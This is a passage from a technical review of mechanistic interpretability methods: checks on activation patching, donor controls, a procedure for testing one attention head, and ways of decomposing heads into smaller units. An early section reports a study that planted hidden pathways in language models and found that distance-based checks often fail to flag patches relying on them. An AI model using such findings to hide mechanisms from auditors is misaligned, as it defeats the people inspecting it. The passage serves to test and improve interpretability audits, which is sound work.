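A threshold of 2 is reasonable for a single number but too low for a long vector. If activations follow a normal distribution in $k$ dimensions, the average of $D^2$ is $k$. $D$ would then be about 8 for a typical output of a 64-dimensional head, and about 64 for a typical vector in the 4,096-dimensional models that Nadaf studied. With the formula as it stands, the threshold would flag almost every natural activation. A safer method is to calculate $D$ for natural activations that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and to flag only patched activations whose $D$ is above, say, the 99th percentile of those values.

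The 10% rule can wrongly classify a patch as pernicious. Patching an important component should have a large effect, so the rule classifies such a patch as pernicious whenever it is also far from normal, even if it works through the usual mechanism. For example, the distance may lie entirely in directions that don't affect later layers.

A small distance is no guarantee either. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with $\mu$, for which $D$ is exactly zero, even if the head never writes anything like $\mu$. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested distances more systematically by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which patches depended on them. Among patches that produced the intended answer, the study calculated how often one that relied on a planted pathway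 lay further from natural activations than one that did not. A distance measure that could not distinguish the two kinds of patch would score 0.5.

When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches were usually closer to normal than the genuine ones. This is plausibly because a small change can tip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism needs a larger one. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models, tasks and kinds of pathway. In a separate synthetic test, thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

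*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* instead proposes keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measuring how much of the decision disappears. In Grant and colleagues' small classifier, for example, holding $u_3$ at zero lowers the score of the patch that used the hidden pathway from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the other patch's score at 0.25.

This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed single neurons outside their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on neurons outside their range. This suggests that standard patches rarely succeed through the first kind of hidden pathway, but the check would have missed nearly all the unusual combinations.

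It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would not detect a change in where later heads attend. The interventions in these tests changed the residual stream, so the figures do not show how often head ablations activate hidden pathways.

Optimised interventions are the most suspect. On the pronoun task, when DAS directions were trained in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of their successes came mostly through those pathways.

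### Choosing the donor prompt

When a patch changes the answer, the cause may be the property under study or something else about the donor, the prompt that the inserted output came from. Donor controls vary the donor to distinguish these two possibilities.

Wessel's models had to infer a rule from sequences of three arbitrary words. In the rule ABA the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Gemma 2 2B applied ABA correctly 99% of the time after ten examples but only 17% after one. Wessel patched heads thought to carry the rule, taking their outputs from a prompt with ten examples and inserting them into one with a single example. The matched donor included the target's own example. A second donor used the same rule with entirely different words, and a further control patched random heads outside the circuit. These are the accuracies on ABA:

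| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Same rule, different words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the donor's words made no difference, so the heads' outputs seem to carry something independent of those words. Donors with different words produced about 69% of the full improvement in Gemma and about 52% in Qwen, and the rest apparently depended on shared words. Intervening on random heads also raised Llama's accuracy by seven points, so some of its improvement is not specific to the chosen heads.

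These controls do not rule out that the patch only signals that some pattern exists. Testing that requires donors with opposite rules. Wessel used such donors on prompts with no examples, where Gemma followed ABA 1% of the time and ABB 7.5% without patching. Patching the same heads from an ABA donor raised the ABA rate to 31%, and patching from an ABB donor raised the ABB rate to 41.5%. Even when the donors shared no words with the prompt, the rates were 23% and 36.5%. A general signal that a pattern exists could not favour opposite answers to the same prompt, so this is good evidence that the heads' outputs carry the rule. It does not show that those outputs could override a different rule already established by the prompt.

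### A procedure for one head

The checks work best in an order that finds cheap mistakes first. Huang's main analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an ordinary computer processor, so there is little reason to skip the early steps. For a claim such as "this head copies names", a reasonable order is:

| Step | Threat it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, prompts, metric, replacement value and what result would refute it | Choosing a favourable set-up afterwards | Whether the set-up suits the model |
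| 2. Confirm that the layer's output changes by exactly the head's contribution | A misplaced intervention | Every question of interpretation |
| 3. Use a graded metric, report the answer's rank, and pick control tasks the model can do | Floors, ceilings and mere changes in confidence | Behaviour that the metric ignores |
| 4. Select the head on some prompts and measure it on others | Lucky selection | Quirks that all the prompts share |
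| 5. Repeat with a second replacement value | An effect of one particular value | Faults common to both values |
| 6. Compare with heads in the same layer and with size-matched changes | A fragile layer or position | Sensitivity to the head's direction, whatever it carries |
| 7. Measure other tasks, and do the same for random heads | General damage and fragile tasks | Functions that those tasks do not use |
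| 8. Check later units for values outside their normal range | Hidden pathways through single units | Unusual combinations and changes in later attention |
| 9. Ablate likely backup heads as well, and apply the four-point test to important pairs | Self-repair and redundancy | Interactions in larger groups |
| 10. Patch from donors that differ only in the property named in the claim | An output that carries something else | How the head computes its output |
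| 11. Examine the head on ordinary text | A label too narrow for the head | Rare functions |

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends publishing the exact intervention, thresholds and code so others can recalculate the results. It also suggests repeating an analysis with randomised weights or labels. If the proposed explanation still holds, it cannot depend on anything the model learned.

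A head that passes steps 1 to 6 affects the task, and step 7 can show that it affects this task more than others. To claim that the head copies names, the researcher also needs evidence from steps 10 and 11, including where it attends and what it writes. If the head shows no effect at step 4, the researcher should try step 9 before dismissing it, because a null result can mean that several components share the work (*Position*, 2026).

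## Units other than the whole head

Controls can show that a head matters for a task, but they can't separate the functions of a head that has several. That takes smaller units, or units that cut across heads. Five methods look for such units:

| Method | Input | Training target | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | outputs of all heads in a layer | the same outputs | a direction in the layer's output |
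| Multi-token transcoder | residual stream and the heads' attention patterns | what the layer writes | a direction read at one position and a direction written at another |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | residual stream | what the layer writes | a tiny head that reads one direction and writes one |
| Singular directions | weights of a head or MLP | the model's predictions on one task | a pair of read and write directions fixed by the weights |
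| Parameter decomposition | weights of the whole model | the model's predictions on general text | a learned pair of read and write directions in one weight matrix |

### Features of a layer's output

Kissane and colleagues, whose autoencoders were the basis for the survey of GPT-2 small's heads, joined the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector $r$, taken before the output projection. The autoencoder rewrites this vector as

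$$r = \sum_k f_k(r)\, d_k + b + \varepsilon$$

where the $d_k$ are learned directions, the strengths $f_k$ are mostly zero, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Training favours a small error and few active features. In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active at a typical position, depending on the layer. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 features per layer and could interpret 60% to 97% of them, with an average of 80%. One feature in a two-layer model activates on a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. In a million tokens, they found only 68 cases that fitted this pattern but didn't activate the feature, and in these "board" was clearly not the word to predict.

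Replacing a layer's output with zeros raises the model's loss. The reconstruction score is the share of that increase avoided by using the autoencoder's output instead of zeros. It ranged from 76% to 99% across GPT-2 small's layers and was 75% in one layer of Gemma-2B. These scores look better because zeroing does so much damage. For example, if zeroing a layer raises the loss by 1.0 nat, using its mean output raises it by 0.3 and using the autoencoder's output raises it by 0.15, the score is 85% relative to zeroing but 50% relative to the mean.

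With such features, an experimenter can subtract $f_k d_k$ from $r$ and leave everything else in place, including the error. For head 10.2, this might stop it completing web addresses without affecting how it copies digits. But the features describe only what the heads wrote, not why a head attended where it did, so the experimenter can't use them to divide its QK circuit.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, argues that when heads are joined, a single feature can respond both to a shape detected by one head and to a string of letters detected by another. The paper avoids this by giving each head its own encoder. Its argument assumes that different heads do different jobs. If several heads share a function, separate encoders would split that function between them, which is why Kissane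 and colleagues joined the heads.

### Features that move between positions

A multi-token transcoder describes both ends of the movement. Jermyn and colleagues compute the strength $a_f(x_j)$ of each feature at the position it comes from, move it with the feature's own mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and write it along a direction $d_f$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f \Big( \sum_{j \le i} \sum_h m_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\, a_f(x_j) \Big)\, d_f$$

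The weights $m_{f,h}$ measure how much feature $f$ relies on head $h$. Training minimises the squared error, with one penalty that keeps most features inactive and another that keeps features from staying inactive on every input. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

The patterns $A^h$ come unchanged from the original model, so a transcoder can recombine them but doesn't explain how they form. In a multiple-choice question, for example, Jermyn and colleagues note that all the interesting computation is in choosing which answer to attend to. They tried to break attention scores into matching pairs of query and key features. When each pair used one query direction and one key direction, they struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with few active features, and about a thousand induction features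 accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

Lorsa learns new attention patterns instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads, with about 6,000 small ones. Each small head $h$ computes a single number and writes it along a single direction:

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^h_i\, w^h_o$$

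Only the $K = 64$ heads with the largest values contribute at each position. Training minimized the squared error between $\hat{y}_i$ and the original layer's output, and left about 11% of the variance unexplained. To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit from some examples and then predict its activity on others. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

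The small heads can be very specific. In a version trained on Llama-3.1-8B, three of them fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

He and colleagues also traced the small heads back to the original ones. In Pythia-160M, about half came mainly from a single original head, a quarter from two and a quarter from three or more. These proportions don't settle whether real models spread functions over heads in a way that makes each head unreadable. For example, one small head that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads themselves.

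The small heads are not fully independent, since groups of 64 share one QK circuit. That circuit has as many dimensions as an original head's, because performance fell sharply when He and colleagues made it smaller. Jermyn and colleagues also had trouble with single pairs of directions. Together, these results suggest that computing where a head attends often takes many dimensions at once.

A replacement layer can match the original layer's outputs without working the same way. Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layer it imitates, and its unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4% when it was forced to keep the original QK weights. Part of its accuracy therefore depends on attention patterns that no original head has.

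### Functions that need several directions

Luger and colleagues object that autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all write each feature along a single direction. That suits a rule such as "after this phrase, predict that word", but not copying. A unit with read direction $w_v$ and write direction $w_o$ turns any attended token $x$ into

$$(w_v \cdot x)\, w_o$$

The token affects only the size of the unit's output, which always lies along $w_o$. One unit can copy "Mary" and another "John", but a single unit can't write a different name for each token. A head that copies any word will therefore appear as many features, each for one word or type of word.

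Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token is next by induction", and Lorsa's heads include separate ones for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Removing one of these features or heads shows that the model can no longer copy a certain kind of word, but not that a general rule for copying exists.

Clustering features did not show a clear split between functions that need one direction and functions that need many. Jermyn and colleagues found that many induction features used nearly the same mixture of heads, so they clustered features by their mixtures. Such a split should have produced distinct populations of small and large clusters, but cluster sizes varied smoothly, with no obvious point at which to stop merging.

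Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of heads with one direction on each side can't approximate every real head well. Perhaps most functions need two to six dimensions, a range researchers have some experience interpreting, but some may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head.

### Singular directions inside a head

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple maps, each with one read direction $v_k$, one write direction $u_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$:

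$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. *Beyond Components* applies this to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to the MLPs. It then learns a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each direction, keeping the masked model's predictions close to the original's (measured by KL divergence) while pushing as many values as possible towards zero:

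| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masks are very sparse, but the low exact match on Greater-Than is hard to reconcile with the description of the damage as minimal. Several years can be valid answers on this task, which may explain some of the mismatches.

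For Name Mover 9.6, *Beyond Components* interprets three of the directions that matter. The first separates names from actions, with an average value of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "gave". The second responds to names in general, often more strongly at their first mention, and the third picks out the first token of the text. The third looks like a separate job, but the first two could both help the head find names to copy. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that the masks don't establish what each direction causes.

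There is a more basic difficulty. Singular directions must be perpendicular, and a head's functions need not be. Suppose one function reads $(1,0)$ and writes $(1,0)$, while another reads $(0,1)$ and writes $(0.6, 0.8)$:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,-1)$$

The first singular direction responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. Even though the head has only two functions, removing either direction changes both. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* likewise predicts that singular vectors more often encode combinations of features than single features. It adds that some heads, such as those that detect identical tokens, don't work by testing for a few directions.

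### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition also splits weight matrices into pairs of directions, but it learns them from the effects of removing them. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum, called a subcomponent, outputs $U_c$ scaled by how much of $V_c$ its input contains. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the total equals the original weights exactly.

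A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The method then runs the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\, \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \qquad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 must be kept, and one with importance 0 may be kept, removed or partly removed. Training keeps the altered model's predictions close to the original's under both random masks and adversarial masks, which are chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. Further terms push the importances towards zero, discourage subcomponents that are important on many tokens, and keep $\Delta$ small.

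Requiring that unused parts be removable in any combination is much stricter than requiring that they be removable all at once. Suppose two subcomponents write $+3$ and $-3$ along the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unused in a test that only removed all the unused parts together. Removing either one alone shifts the result by 3, so under the stricter requirement both have to count as used.

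Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone makes up a separate set of weights for each training text, and each set produces the right output only for its own text. Switching on one set at a time reproduces the model perfectly but explains nothing about it. This fails under the stricter rule because the sets interfere when several are on together.

The rule is less informative about backups. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the right output, the method can mark one as important and the other as unused, because every combination that includes the first works. The method can therefore miss a redundant mechanism on a given prompt, much as researchers can when they ablate heads one at a time.

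Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever used, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. With all subcomponents switched on and $\Delta$ removed, the loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. The loss was 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 when only subcomponents with an importance above zero stayed on. The increase to 2.94 is larger than it sounds, because the original model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training.

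Adversarial masks did far more damage, and the damage grew with the number of steps spent searching for a bad combination:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unused parts can therefore destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. But they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

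To test interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew with the number available, often because broad features split into narrower ones.

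### Weight in many heads

A layer's query matrix stacks the query weights of all its heads, so the write direction $U_c$ of each subcomponent has six blocks, one per head. Most query and key subcomponents had some weight in every block, and none was confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the computation is distributed.

One reason is that no term in the training objective discourages stray weight in additional heads. Weight in a head also has no effect on attention unless a query subcomponent meets a key subcomponent that lines up with it there. What query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ contribute to head $h$'s attention score is

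$$(V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\; \big(U^{h}_{Q,c}\big)^{\top} R_{\tau}\, U^{h}_{K,c'}\; (V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. Leave the rotation aside, and let the query block be $(2,0)$ in two heads, while the key block is $(2,0)$ in one and $(0,2)$ in the other. The weights have the same size in both heads, but the middle product is 4 in the first and 0 in the second.

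A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" shows the difference in the real model. It has negligible weight outside heads 3 and 5 of its layer (counting from zero). Its interaction with a key subcomponent for "it" is strong in head 3, weak in head 5 and essentially absent elsewhere. Counting every head in which the query subcomponent has any weight, however small, would make this computation look three times as widespread as it is.

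### Attention to the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues make a better case that a behaviour can be spread across heads, using an example from the second layer. Head 1 in that layer places around 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, but several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token.

The layer's largest query subcomponent and largest key subcomponent are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Both have most weight in head 1 but plenty in other heads. Although they are almost always active, they can favour some tokens over others because the rotation $R_\tau$ makes their interaction depend on distance. If they raised every attention score equally, the softmax would not change. In several heads, the interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

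Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. In individual prompts, subtracting only the contribution of this query and key pair from the attention scores had a similar effect across the heads to ablating the query subcomponent. The subtraction is the most specific test, because the query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks to draw attention to the last boundary in the text, and ablating it disturbs both behaviours.

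This is good evidence that one pair of subcomponents directs several heads to recent tokens. It is less clear what the heads do with that attention. They seem to read from different parts of the residual stream, which overlap about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. The parts they write to overlap slightly more. The heads may therefore collect different information from the same tokens, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as very weak.

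Luger and colleagues want an example of attention superposition in which the behaviour is hard to understand from any single head. This mechanism is not such an example, because head 1 is easy to recognise as a previous-token head without any decomposition. The decomposition does show that ablating head 1 would remove only part of the mechanism.

The objection about functions with many directions also applies to parameter decomposition. Each subcomponent has one read direction and one write direction, and at least 17 value subcomponents are associated with moving information from text boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues have a way to cluster subcomponents into larger units, but they rarely used it. It also groups only subcomponents that are important at the same position, and the query and key parts of an induction head may never be important at the same position.

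### Smaller edits and unfamiliar states

Smaller units reduce polysemanticity but don't remove distribution shift. Even before any feature is changed, autoencoder reconstructions lie further from natural activations than natural activations lie from one another. Subtracting one feature while keeping the reconstruction error avoids this shift, but it can still produce a combination of features that no text produces.

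*Beyond Components* replaces the removed part of an OV or MLP direction with its value on a corrupted prompt, and states that later layers therefore receive inputs within their expected distribution. This doesn't follow, because Grant and colleagues proved that combining some directions from one prompt with the rest from another can leave the natural set, whichever perpendicular axes one uses. The paper uses no replacement for the QK directions, so masking them is a partial zero ablation.

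Removing a parameter subcomponent subtracts $(V_c \cdot x)\,U_c$ from the matrix's output, which is the same as setting that contribution to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues note that working on parameters avoids having to choose a replacement value, but when the contribution is nearly constant, removing it can still give later layers inputs they don't normally receive, as zero ablation can.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a prompt ending in "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating all but one of the last attention layer's output subcomponents in the circuit lowered that probability only to 0.498. Ablating the remaining one, which behaves like a constant, essentially destroyed the prediction. They attribute this effect to the subcomponent's role in setting the usual size of activations, not to any sophisticated computation.

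The training offers some protection because it tests many states in which unused subcomponents are missing. But it never removes the important subcomponents, which are usually what an experimenter wants to ablate.

Fitting a decomposition can create pathways that the original model lacked. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 using only two sentences about facts, warns that training can add new computation to components that those sentences don't use. The resulting circuit may be smaller and predict the right word without showing how GPT-2 predicts it.

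### Rebuilding a head from its parts

Luger and colleagues propose testing whether a method can rebuild the line-width head from parts that each perform one of its three behaviours. Nobody has yet shown that a method can do this for any known polysemantic head.

The closest results are more limited. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also decomposed a toy transformer with one head in each of its two layers, but that model had learned only induction, so it had no unrelated functions to separate. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed the attention of GPT-2's induction head 5.5 in a sentence about Mary and John. Two parts contributed most to the attention from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", one for names in the query and one for "the previous token was a name" in the key. Editing both removed the induction pattern completely. This shows which parts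 the pattern needs in this sentence, but Luger and colleagues' test also requires the parts to account for everything else the head does.

Even exact knowledge of the parts would not make them independent. Contributions to an attention score add up, but the softmax makes them compete. Suppose one part of a head adds 2 to the score of the previous token, another adds 2 to the score of the last comma, and a third token scores 0:

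| | Previous token | Comma | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with both parts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Attention without the comma part | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The head's parts compete within one softmax, so removing the part for commas strengthens the head's attention to the previous token, even though the experimenter did not change that function. Three separate heads would each have their own softmax and would have to reproduce this competition in some other way. The line-width head is a sensible place to start because its behaviours begin at different tokens (line breaks, word fragments and the endings of years) and so should rarely compete.
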